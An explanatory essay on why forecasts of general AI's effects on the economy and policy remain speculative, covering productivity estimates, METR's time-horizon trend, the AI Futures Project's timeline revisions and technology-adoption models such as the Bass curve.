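# Why forecasts of how general AI will enter the economy and public policy remain speculative

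## What a forecast of AI's integration has to predict

General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI able to do most or all of the cognitive work that people do. Economists, computer scientists and professional forecasters who study its integration try to predict how much firms, households and government offices will use it, and how that use will affect output, jobs and law. Their forecasts differ widely. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, calculated in 2024 that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, place this estimate at the sceptical end of the literature. At the other end, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, give about even odds that AI will automate work widely by 2100 and that world output will then grow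 by more than 30 percent a year. Over ten years, Acemoglu's figure would leave output less than 1 percent higher than it would otherwise have been, while growth of 30 percent a year would multiply output almost fourteen times.

The forecasts differ this much partly because they answer different questions. Acemoglu estimated what AI roughly like today's would add within a decade, while Erdil and Besiroglu asked what happens if AI can replace human labour almost everywhere at any time this century. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) attribute most of the spread to AI researchers expecting general AI while most economists leave it out of their estimates.

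People who assume the same AI capabilities still disagree about the economic effects. In Asterisk's debate *The Great Inflection*, two researchers discussed a world in which AI does the vast majority of tasks that people do now. One put the chance of explosive growth at 65 percent and the other at 10 to 20 percent. Karger and colleagues surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate short-range probability forecasts). The respondents' disagreement about the long run came mostly from different beliefs about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less from different beliefs about how fast AI will improve. The survey is better evidence on this point than a comparison of published studies, because everyone answered the same questions.

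Forecasts also diverge because forecasters multiply several uncertain quantities, which turns modest differences in each into a large difference in the product. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two papers from 2024 that use the same formula. Their results differ by a factor of about ten, although no single input differs by more than a factor of three.

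### Four predictions in a row

A forecast of integration has to make four predictions, each taking the earlier ones as given: what AI systems will be able to do by some date; how widely people and firms will use them, and for which tasks; how that use will affect output and jobs; and how governments will respond. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, consider it plausible that progress between now and 2030 slows, continues at its recent pace or accelerates dramatically, so the later predictions have to start from a wide range of possible capabilities.

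Suppose that by 2029 an AI system can turn a small firm's invoices, receipts and bank statements into correct accounts as cheaply and reliably as a human bookkeeper. Forecasts of this capability would be right, but the firm might still not use it, perhaps because its records are in three programs that don't share data, its accountant refuses to sign accounts that nobody has checked, and the owner has more urgent concerns. Anton Korinek, who leads Anthropic's economic studies of transformative AI, said in NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026) that if nobody uses the AI, "it's not going to have an economic impact." Fortune (2026) reported in August that Acemoglu had found little evidence of wide adoption beyond coding.

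Even if the firm and most of its competitors adopt the system, output may hardly change. If bookkeeping makes up 1 percent of the firm's costs and the AI saves a quarter of that, total costs fall by 0.25 percent, before the firm pays for the software and for someone to check its work. Acemoglu told Fortune (2026) in June that even widespread automation yields little if the improvement is marginal or the costs of integration cancel it out. A forecast can also underestimate the benefit. An owner who sees accurate accounts every week instead of once a year might drop a product that loses money, and no estimate of hours saved on bookkeeping would include that gain.

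Predicting output is not enough to predict employment either. The firm can dismiss its bookkeeper, or it can ask the bookkeeper to chase unpaid bills. If bookkeeping becomes cheaper, firms that never kept proper accounts may also start paying for them. Standard economic models do not determine the short-run effect on employment, as Karger and colleagues point out, partly because automating some tasks often makes others more valuable.

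If many bookkeepers lose their jobs to AI software, a government might pay for their retraining, tax the software, require a human signature on every set of accounts, or do nothing. Employment figures alone are not enough to predict which it will choose, and they arrive late. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who risk entrenching ineffective measures if they act early and leaving society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. A forecaster therefore has to guess how long officials will wait as well as which response they will prefer.

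A forecaster who is 80 percent sure of each of the four predictions, given that the ones before it hold, should be only about 41 percent sure that all four will hold. Long, detailed stories about AI and the economy tend to seem more likely than this calculation implies.

A forecast can also come out roughly right for the wrong reasons. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), since revised, cites an October 2026 interview in which Acemoglu acknowledged that agentic AI (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) had arrived faster than he had anticipated, but maintained that adoption in production remained slow. A low productivity figure would be compatible with that history, but the figure alone would not vindicate the view of AI's capabilities that went into the original estimate.

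### Later links act on earlier ones

Later links in the chain can also affect earlier ones. The rule that requires a human signature on accounts, for example, is a government response that slows adoption. Tax law can speed adoption. Karger and colleagues cite work arguing that existing tax systems let firms deduct the cost of automation while taxing labour, which favours replacing the bookkeeper. Governments could also restrict the development of AI itself. Erdil and Besiroglu take seriously the possibility that this would slow growth, though they think it would generally need lasting worldwide coordination that may be infeasible.

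AI's output can also affect its further development. Firms that earn more from AI can spend more on building it, and AI that does research can help produce the next generation. Adoption can also lead to more adoption. *The Tragedy of Productivity* argues that a firm may feel unable to pass up even a small saving once its competitors have taken it.

Forecasts can also change the outcomes they predict. A widely believed prediction of mass unemployment among clerical workers could prompt laws that prevent it. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, list this reflexivity among the obstacles to checking such forecasts.

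Most models leave out these loops to remain solvable. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) states that its model omits political economy and some of the feedback between research and automation, and so cannot produce the runaway growth that other models allow. These omissions are reasonable for a model that stops at 2030, but they mean that the absence of runaway growth from its results is not evidence against runaway growth.

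### What the terms mean

Forecasts of general AI depend on how forecasters define the term, and definitions vary. Sarma and colleagues use it for systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. Other researchers require systems to match the best human experts in virtually every cognitive task. Sarma and colleagues also discuss a 2023 survey of AI researchers, in which the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. The median date for the full automation of labour, which sounds nearly equivalent, was 2116, 69 years later. Full automation also requires employers to deploy the machines, which explains some of the gap, but I doubt that many respondents had thought through a seven-decade delay.

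Some definitions of advanced AI include its economic effects. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* cites a definition of transformative AI as AI that drives world output to grow by 20 to 30 percent a year. Predicting when such AI will arrive therefore also means predicting adoption and output.

Productivity is output per unit of input, most often per hour of work. Total factor productivity (TFP) growth is the part of output growth that additional labour and capital do not explain, and economists usually use it to measure technology's contribution. A firm that doubles its output by doubling its staff and machines has not raised its TFP. Acemoglu's 0.07 points refer to TFP, while Erdil and Besiroglu's 30 percent refers to total world output, so the two numbers are not directly comparable.

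A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, spreads widely, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. O'Neill and colleagues classify AI as one, which gives reason to expect its effects to be large but slow. Sarma and colleagues cite research in which productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after the first use of electricity.

An unconditional forecast weighs all the possibilities the forecaster considers, while a conditional forecast assumes that something else happens first. Economists in the survey by Karger and colleagues expected the American economy to grow by about 2.5 percent a year, all things considered, and by 3.5 percent if AI progress is rapid. Quoting the second figure without its condition misstates the forecast. Scenarios are even less like predictions. Korinek and colleagues calculate growth of 15 percent a year by 2030 in their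 extreme scenario, but attach no probability to it.

Resolving a forecast means checking it against what happened, under rules fixed in advance. "AI will do most bookkeeping by 2030" cannot be resolved until someone decides whether "most" refers to firms, hours or transactions, and whose figures to use. The problem is worse for general AI. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasting platforms have to choose concrete criteria for it, which narrows what is being predicted and probably makes the predicted dates earlier.

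### How people have forecast technology

The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) traces modern technology forecasting to *Toward New Horizons*, a 1945 committee report for the US Army Air Forces. One forceful member can sway a committee, so RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s and 1960s to reduce that influence. Experts answer a questionnaire separately and give their reasons, the organisers send everyone an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their answers. The rounds continue until the answers settle or the organisers reach a preset limit. The method still pushes experts towards consensus, and it may average out the view of a lone dissenter who knows something the others don't.

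Where forecasters had measurements, they extended trends. The standard example is Gordon Moore's 1965 observation about the steady improvement of computer chips. For adoption, they often fitted an S-curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. Both techniques assume that whatever drove the trend will continue to drive it. Scenario writers instead described several internally consistent futures, without making that assumption. IEEE's *Technology forecasting* explains that scenarios help most when nobody can reduce the main uncertainties and some errors do far more harm than others.

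The National Research Council's definition of technology forecasting includes a technology's "rate of diffusion" but not its effects on jobs or politics. Economists have approached the economic effects with growth models, sets of equations that relate output to labour, capital and ideas. Robin Hanson applied one to machine intelligence in 2001. The modeller assumes a level of AI capability and calculates what follows, so the results are forecasts conditional on that assumption. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) attributes the range of results to different assumptions about which tasks AI covers, how those tasks depend on one another, how fast AI spreads and whether it speeds up invention.

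Forecasting tournaments came from research on judgement. Participants attach probabilities to questions with fixed resolution rules, and the organisers score them afterwards. Researchers coined the word "superforecaster" in tournaments on geopolitical questions. Expert panels now answer similar questions about AI. In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published the first results from a panel that covers AI capabilities, adoption and impact. Forecasters can use judgement on any link, including government response, for which there is no well-tested equation or trend.

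### Three tests for "speculative"

A forecast is speculative, in the strict sense, if it rests on untested assumptions, would change greatly under other defensible assumptions, and comes from a method with no record of scored forecasts that far ahead. This meaning is more useful than the looser one people often intend, which is that they find the forecast far-fetched.

The first test is whether the premises hold. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that predicting explosive growth means extending economic models beyond the conditions in which anyone has validated them. The second test is how sensitive the result is to its inputs. Acemoglu's framework gives a productivity gain of under 1 percent over ten years with his inputs, and about 20 percent with those in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025). Deciding which inputs are defensible takes some judgement, but a result that varies this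 much needs more support than the formula can provide. The third test is whether there is a track record over a similar time horizon. Good scores on questions about next year are little evidence of accuracy about 2050, and Sarma and colleagues find that the field lacks resolved forecasts of general AI against which to check anyone's calibration.

These three tests apply separately to capability trends, adoption curves, productivity estimates, growth models, policy predictions, expert probabilities and market prices, and a forecast that fails one test is in a better position than one that fails all three. A forecast that AI will barely affect the economy needs tested assumptions and a record as much as a forecast of large change does. O'Neill and colleagues observe that the low estimates account only for the capabilities of recent models, such as GPT-4, and not future ones.

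## Extrapolating what AI systems will be able to do

To predict what AI systems will be able to do by a given date, forecasters usually test successive models on the same tasks and extend the trend. Most test scores are poorly suited to this. An increase from 60 to 80 percent on an exam doesn't measure how much more useful the newer model is, and scores can't rise above 100 percent. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, instead measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, based on how long they take skilled humans. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its AI 2027 scenario, has called METR's test the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

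### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first measures how long tasks take people. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which is less affected by one very slow attempt than the ordinary mean is. Where METR has no reliable timings, it relies mainly on expert estimates.

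An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the results, which relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50 percent horizon, or the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80 percent horizon is the shorter length at which the model succeeds 80 percent of the time. For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, METR measured a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes. The forum user tdo (2025) posted both figures at the time in *tdko's Shortform*. These two horizons imply that b is about 0.8, which gives GPT-5 roughly a one in four chance on a task that takes a person eight hours.

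A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks and has little to do with how long a model runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they finish. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance on every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

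To find the trend, METR plots the horizons of the leading models against their release dates on a logarithmic scale, where steady doubling makes a straight line whose slope gives the doubling time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure and found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. In January 2026, using a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated the long-run doubling time at 196 days, or about six and a half months.

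Estimates of how quickly the length of tasks AI can complete doubles depend on how far back the trend line starts. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated a doubling time of 210 days for the historical trend, 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months. Forecasters can treat the recent speed-up as lasting or temporary. The forum post *METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, argues that it is temporary because AI companies have been rapidly increasing the computing power they use for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), and progress will slow once this makes up a sizable fraction of their total computing power.

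### Turning a trend into a date

Suppose the best model has a horizon of 3 hours and a forecaster wants to know when the horizon will reach a working month, or 167 hours. That is 56 times as long, so the horizon has to double about 5.8 times. If the forecaster decides that the important threshold is a working year of 2,000 hours, the horizon has to double about 9.4 times.

| Threshold | Doublings from 3 hours | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
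|---|---|---|---|
| Working month (167 hours) | 5.8 | 23 months | 41 months |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 9.4 | 38 months | 66 months |

Raising the threshold from a month to a year delays the forecast date by 15 or 25 months, depending on the doubling time. Lengthening the doubling time from four months to seven delays it by 18 or 28 months, depending on the threshold. The choice of threshold therefore matters about as much as the trend, but more data on AI models will settle only the trend, because the threshold depends on what work consists of. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and a bookkeeper's year contains many such short jobs. A firm may need a horizon far shorter than a year to automate them.

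Firms may also need AI systems that fail far less than half the time. An employer would not keep a bookkeeper who got half the accounts wrong. GPT-5's 80 percent horizon was about five and a half times shorter than its 50 percent horizon. Requiring 80 percent success would therefore delay reaching any threshold by about 10 months if horizons double every four months, or 17 months if they double every seven. METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

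### Where the measurements run out

The starting point of the calculation has also become uncertain. METR estimated a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, attributes the wide interval to a test on which models could already do nearly all the tasks. Assuming the horizon doubles every four months, a month-long horizon is 20 months away if the true value is 5.3 hours and 5 months away if it is 66 hours. In May, when METR added Anthropic's stronger Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

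*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) was METR's next update, published in November. It added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities still improved exponentially, as Newsroom America reported. Longer tasks make it possible to measure more capable systems, but they also make it harder to measure how long people take, since few will spend weeks on a timed task.

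Two reanalyses suggest that the slope of the trend is more trustworthy than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human timings and found that doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to about five months of progress if horizons double every four months. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which has not been tested.

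Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions whether multiplying the time a task takes people by a given factor always makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, then climbed steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A small gain in ability could greatly lengthen a model's time horizon while it was in the range where difficulty hardly rose. Nobody knows whether difficulty rises slowly or steeply among tasks that take people months.

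METR also found that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. It chose not to fit a curve that levels off, because its data show no slowdown and the early part of such a curve looks exponential. Small differences in the data would therefore produce very different estimates of the ceiling. The good fit of an exponential is evidence about the recent past and the near future, but very little evidence about where growth will stop.

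### The AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project uses such trends as inputs to a larger model. The model's main quantity is effective compute, the computing power used in training multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. The model projects the growth of effective compute, including AI's own contribution to the research, and estimates when it will reach the level a given milestone requires. The milestone for coding is the Automated Coder, an AI so capable that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecasters originally set the required level by choosing the time horizon they thought an Automated Coder would have.

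In August 2026 they added two other ways of setting it. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) gave two reasons in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The first is that nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. The second is that people disagree strongly about whether horizons grow faster than exponentially as effective compute increases, and their answers lead to vastly different dates.

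Their preferred alternative is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the simplest version of the method assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a constant rate. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the forecast for an Automated Coder is May 2028.

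The weakest input is today's uplift. Kokotajlo drew on two sources for it. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. In a survey of Anthropic employees, the average answer was 4. If the other inputs stay the same, an uplift of 1.2 moves the date to spring 2029 and an uplift of 4 moves it to autumn 2027.

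Revenue is the other new basis for extrapolation. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Revenue has the advantage of reflecting what customers find useful enough to pay for, but it also depends on prices and on how many firms have adopted AI. A forecast that uses revenue to predict when AI will gain a capability therefore already assumes something about adoption.

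All three anchors gave similar dates, which Eli Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. This agreement is weak confirmation, because the same forecasters chose the inputs for each anchor. Their overall forecasts still differed. Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030, all assuming that companies go as fast as is technically feasible. Lifland gave a 10 percent chance that it would come after October 2070.

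The dispute about faster-than-exponential growth is partly conceptual. A person who can manage a one-year project can probably manage a two-year one, so the step from one year to two may take less new ability than the step from one hour to two. If an Automated Coder needs an unlimited horizon, exponential growth never reaches it. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before. A 3-hour horizon then reaches a working year after 25 months, instead of the 38 it would take if every doubling took four months, and grows without limit as the 40th month approaches.

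Measurements haven't settled whether time horizons are growing exponentially or faster than that. In 2025 a commenter under tdo's post took GPT-5's 25-minute horizon as strong evidence against the accelerating curve in AI 2027. Doubling times have shortened since 2024, which supports acceleration, but a one-time switch to faster exponential growth would look much the same for several years.

### A sudden revision in November 2026

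The AI Futures forecasts changed sharply within three months because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff had spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees at Anthropic. They concluded that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

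The measurement that METR could publish uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the score had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI assistance caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check that judgement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

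In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) used the doubled pace of progress to estimate how much faster researchers must be working. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Training compute is growing at its old rate, so algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so if labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of the algorithmic speedup, or four to nine times. Cotra settled on roughly ten, since the easy ideas run out sooner at a faster pace, and noted that Anthropic staff informally report about twelve. Each step is plausible, but the estimate for algorithms is uncertain, and squaring it makes the result much more uncertain.

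Experiments can test such speed-ups directly, though so far only on a small scale. For *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants one of two Anthropic models and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those with the newer Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This result compares two AI models on a single task, so it neither confirms nor refutes a tenfold gain over working without AI.

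Five days after METR's assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. This is, roughly, an AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given only a 50 percent chance that it would arrive before 2029. The update also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

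There is a good case that the forecasters were right to update. They took METR's figures to mean that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, and even their most aggressive August forecast had given less than a 4 percent chance of that by November. Such an unlikely result was reason to change their minds a great deal, and they did so openly and explained why. Much of the evidence had also been inside Anthropic, where they couldn't see it.

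Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, agrees that large updates were probably wise but adds that they reveal an earlier mistake. Six weeks before, Anthropic's documentation for another AI model had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. The way the forecasting model was repaired is also open to criticism. One of the new forecasts keeps the old model and discards every simulated future that doesn't match METR's estimate, which gives a median of February 2027. That date comes from the small fraction of simulations that happened to fit, in a model that had just failed for reasons the forecasters hadn't firmly established.

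Both views seem largely right. The revision was a reasonable response to METR's estimate, but a model that needed so large a revision after one report is likely to need others. A later revision could also reverse this one. METR would not be surprised if the true acceleration were only 1.3-fold, and if AI caused 80 percent of that, its contribution would be a speed-up of about 1.24. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year, so in that case little would have needed revising.

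Even what AI systems can do now is hard to establish. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, although Anthropic had concluded in August that they had not.

### From benchmarks to paid work

Even an accurate forecast of time horizons would not establish what AI can do in an ordinary job. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a computer can check the results. METR likens its human timings to those of a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do what someone familiar with the project does in eight hours. METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of running automatic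 checks.

One reason to expect this gap to persist is that reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, so AI companies can train for coding and mathematics more easily than for work that depends on judgement. Newsroom America reported that, in METR's November update, models had to design new tests of AI systems and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

For *GDPval*, OpenAI's attempt to measure something closer to paid work, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turn their own work into 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average. For 220 of them, other experts compared the AI's work with a human professional's without knowing which was which. The best model of the time, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional on 47.6 percent. In the same year, METR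 measured time horizons of about two hours. The GDPval score doesn't show that AI could do half of these jobs, because each task came with full instructions and all the necessary files, while employees often have to work out what the task is. The models also did worse when the researchers gave them less context.

In a newer test, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real work from Epoch AI, the research organisation that publishes the capabilities index. None of the models, including the two that top the index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Epoch is only one employer and its work is unusual, but the result shows that the best benchmark scores don't guarantee acceptable work.

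The gap may also be large when measured in time horizons. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR's trend with OpenAI's and Google's data on how their models performed in real internal work. At 80 percent success, the horizon implied by METR's test was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. These ratios are rough, because Naam estimated METR's horizons from index scores and the companies define tasks differently from METR. Taken at face value, a factor of 33 is about five doublings, so real work would trail the benchmark by about 20 months if horizons double every four months. Naam also found that OpenAI's horizon on real work grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, the delay will lengthen.

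The benchmarks also cover a small part of the economy. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that about 40 percent of benchmarking effort goes into areas such as mathematics and coding, whose occupations account for 3.5 percent of American jobs. The paper simulates workers in every American occupation as they use a chatbot, and estimates that current models could save substantial time on at least half the tasks in 47 percent of occupations. The simulated workers always try the AI, but people were making little use of Claude on 79 percent of the tasks with large predicted savings. Apart from limits such as the inability to do physical work, the main obstacles were privacy and proprietary software, neither of which a time horizon measures.

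## Predicting how fast firms and people adopt AI

Once an AI system can do a piece of work, a forecaster still has to predict how many firms and people will use it, and for how much of what they do. Forecasters usually start with the S-curve. In the standard account, a few users adopt early, most of the others switch once the technology is proven, and the cautious follow slowly. In 1957, the economist Zvi Griliches fitted such curves to the spread of hybrid corn in the American Midwest, as Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026) recount in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*.

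The simplest S-curve is the logistic:

share of adopters = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

Here t is time, K is the ceiling that adoption approaches, b sets how fast adoption rises, and a sets when the rise happens. Adoption grows fastest when it reaches half the ceiling.

### The Bass model

Frank Bass, a marketing professor, published a widely used variant in 1969:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

F is the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted, dF/dt is how fast that share grows, and 1 − F is the share who have not yet adopted. Those who haven't adopted yet adopt at a rate of p a year regardless of what others do, and at an additional rate of qF because others have adopted. A shop owner who buys accounting AI after a sales call contributes to p, and one who buys it because two competitors use it contributes to q. If p is zero, the model becomes a logistic curve. With p = 0.03 and q = 0.38,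 close to the averages marketing research has found for consumer products, adoption grows fastest after about six years, when 46 percent of eventual adopters have the product.

Forecasters usually estimate p and q from sales. If M is the number of eventual adopters and N the number so far, the model implies that the number of new adopters each year is

pM + (q − p)N − (q/M)N²

Regressing yearly adopters on N and N² gives three coefficients, enough to solve for p, q and M. For a product without a sales history, forecasters borrow p and q from one they consider similar. For AI they could choose spreadsheets, smartphones or electric motors, and the forecast would depend mostly on that choice.

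Bass's model attributes the S-shape to imitation, but differences among firms can produce the same shape. Fink and colleagues describe models in which characteristics such as a firm's size and its workers' skills determine when it adopts. As a technology gets steadily cheaper or better, it becomes worthwhile for a few unusual firms first, then for the many typical ones, then for the rest. Both explanations can fit the same history but imply different responses to the release of a much better AI model. If firms mostly imitate one another, the new model changes little until their competitors use it, whereas many firms can adopt at once if they have been waiting for AI to become good enough.

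### Why early data can't fix the ceiling

Suppose that 2 percent of firms use a technology when someone first measures it, and 4 percent a year later. Logistic curves with very different ceilings pass through both points:

| Years after first measurement | Ceiling of 100% | Ceiling of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 7.8% | 7.2% |
| 3 | 15% | 11% |
| 5 | 42% | 17% |
| 10 | 96% | 20% |

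After two years the curves are only 0.6 percentage points apart, and real surveys are too noisy to detect such a gap. The Census Bureau's fortnightly Business Trends and Outlook Survey is the main official measure of AI use by American firms. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a table of the survey's results by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows that the share of firms using AI fell by 1.4 points between two consecutive surveys in early 2026, although it rose strongly over the year as a whole.

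Early trends in firms' AI use, both rising and falling, have already proved poor guides to later use. Until late 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI in producing goods or services. Poleg, in *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, estimates that the trend in their answers steepened from 1.2 to 4.4 percentage points a year around August 2024, so extending the earlier trend would have predicted far too little use a year later. In September 2025, the investment firm Apollo published a chart in which use by large firms appeared to have peaked at about 14 percent and started to fall. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, updated the chart a year later. Part of the difference arose because the Bureau had broadened its question, but under the new question use by firms with at least 250 employees still rose from about 30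 percent in February to 41 percent in October.

The recent data don't fit a logistic curve with a fixed ceiling. Percentage growth along such a curve slows from the beginning, but in three-survey averages from Kent Applied's table, the number of firms using AI rose 13 percent over the 20 weeks to mid-April 2026 and 22 percent over the next 22 weeks. One likely reason is that AI improved. Unlike the ceiling for a hybrid corn seed, which depends on how much land suits it, the ceiling for AI depends on what AI can do, so a forecaster can't estimate it from adoption data alone.

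Short-range forecasts have done better. The Census Bureau also asks firms whether they expect to use AI in six months. A Bureau of Economic Analysis paper, reported on by TechInformed, compared these expectations with what happened. In the third quarter of 2023, firms' answers implied that the share using AI would grow by more than a quarter, but it grew by 14 percent. In the fourth quarter of 2025, just over 20 percent expected to be using AI six months later, and just over 21 percent were. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 20 and 23 percent of firms surveyed up to early May 2026 expected to be using AI in six months. By the start of November, 25 percent were using it, slightly more than firms had expected.

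### How long earlier technologies took

For longer forecasts, economists use the history of earlier technologies. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2008) studied 15 technologies, from steamships to the internet, in 166 countries between 1820 and 2003. They inferred when each country adopted each technology from how its use grew afterwards. In their model, growth slows after adoption, most sharply in the early years, so if growth in steamship tonnage was slowing faster in Japan than in Argentina, Japan had probably started later. The method gave plausible and precise dates for 836 of the 1,278 combinations of country and technology with enough data, but for 394 others it put adoption more than ten years before the technology was invented.

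The lag between invention and adoption averaged 47 years, with a median of 35. The final version of the paper, Comin and Hobijn (2010), gives an average of 45. The lags varied widely, with a standard deviation of 39 years, and were 4.3 years shorter for each decade later that a technology was invented.

Karger and colleagues cite this research as evidence that even the most powerful technologies can take decades to reshape economies, and economists in their survey gave adoption lags as one reason to expect growth close to its historical trend. But Comin and Hobijn measure the lag only until a country starts using a technology, not until its use is widespread. Americans could use ChatGPT on the day OpenAI released it, so the American lag for chatbots is close to zero. The average lag of 47 years is therefore little help in predicting how long American firms will take to use chatbots for most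 of their work.

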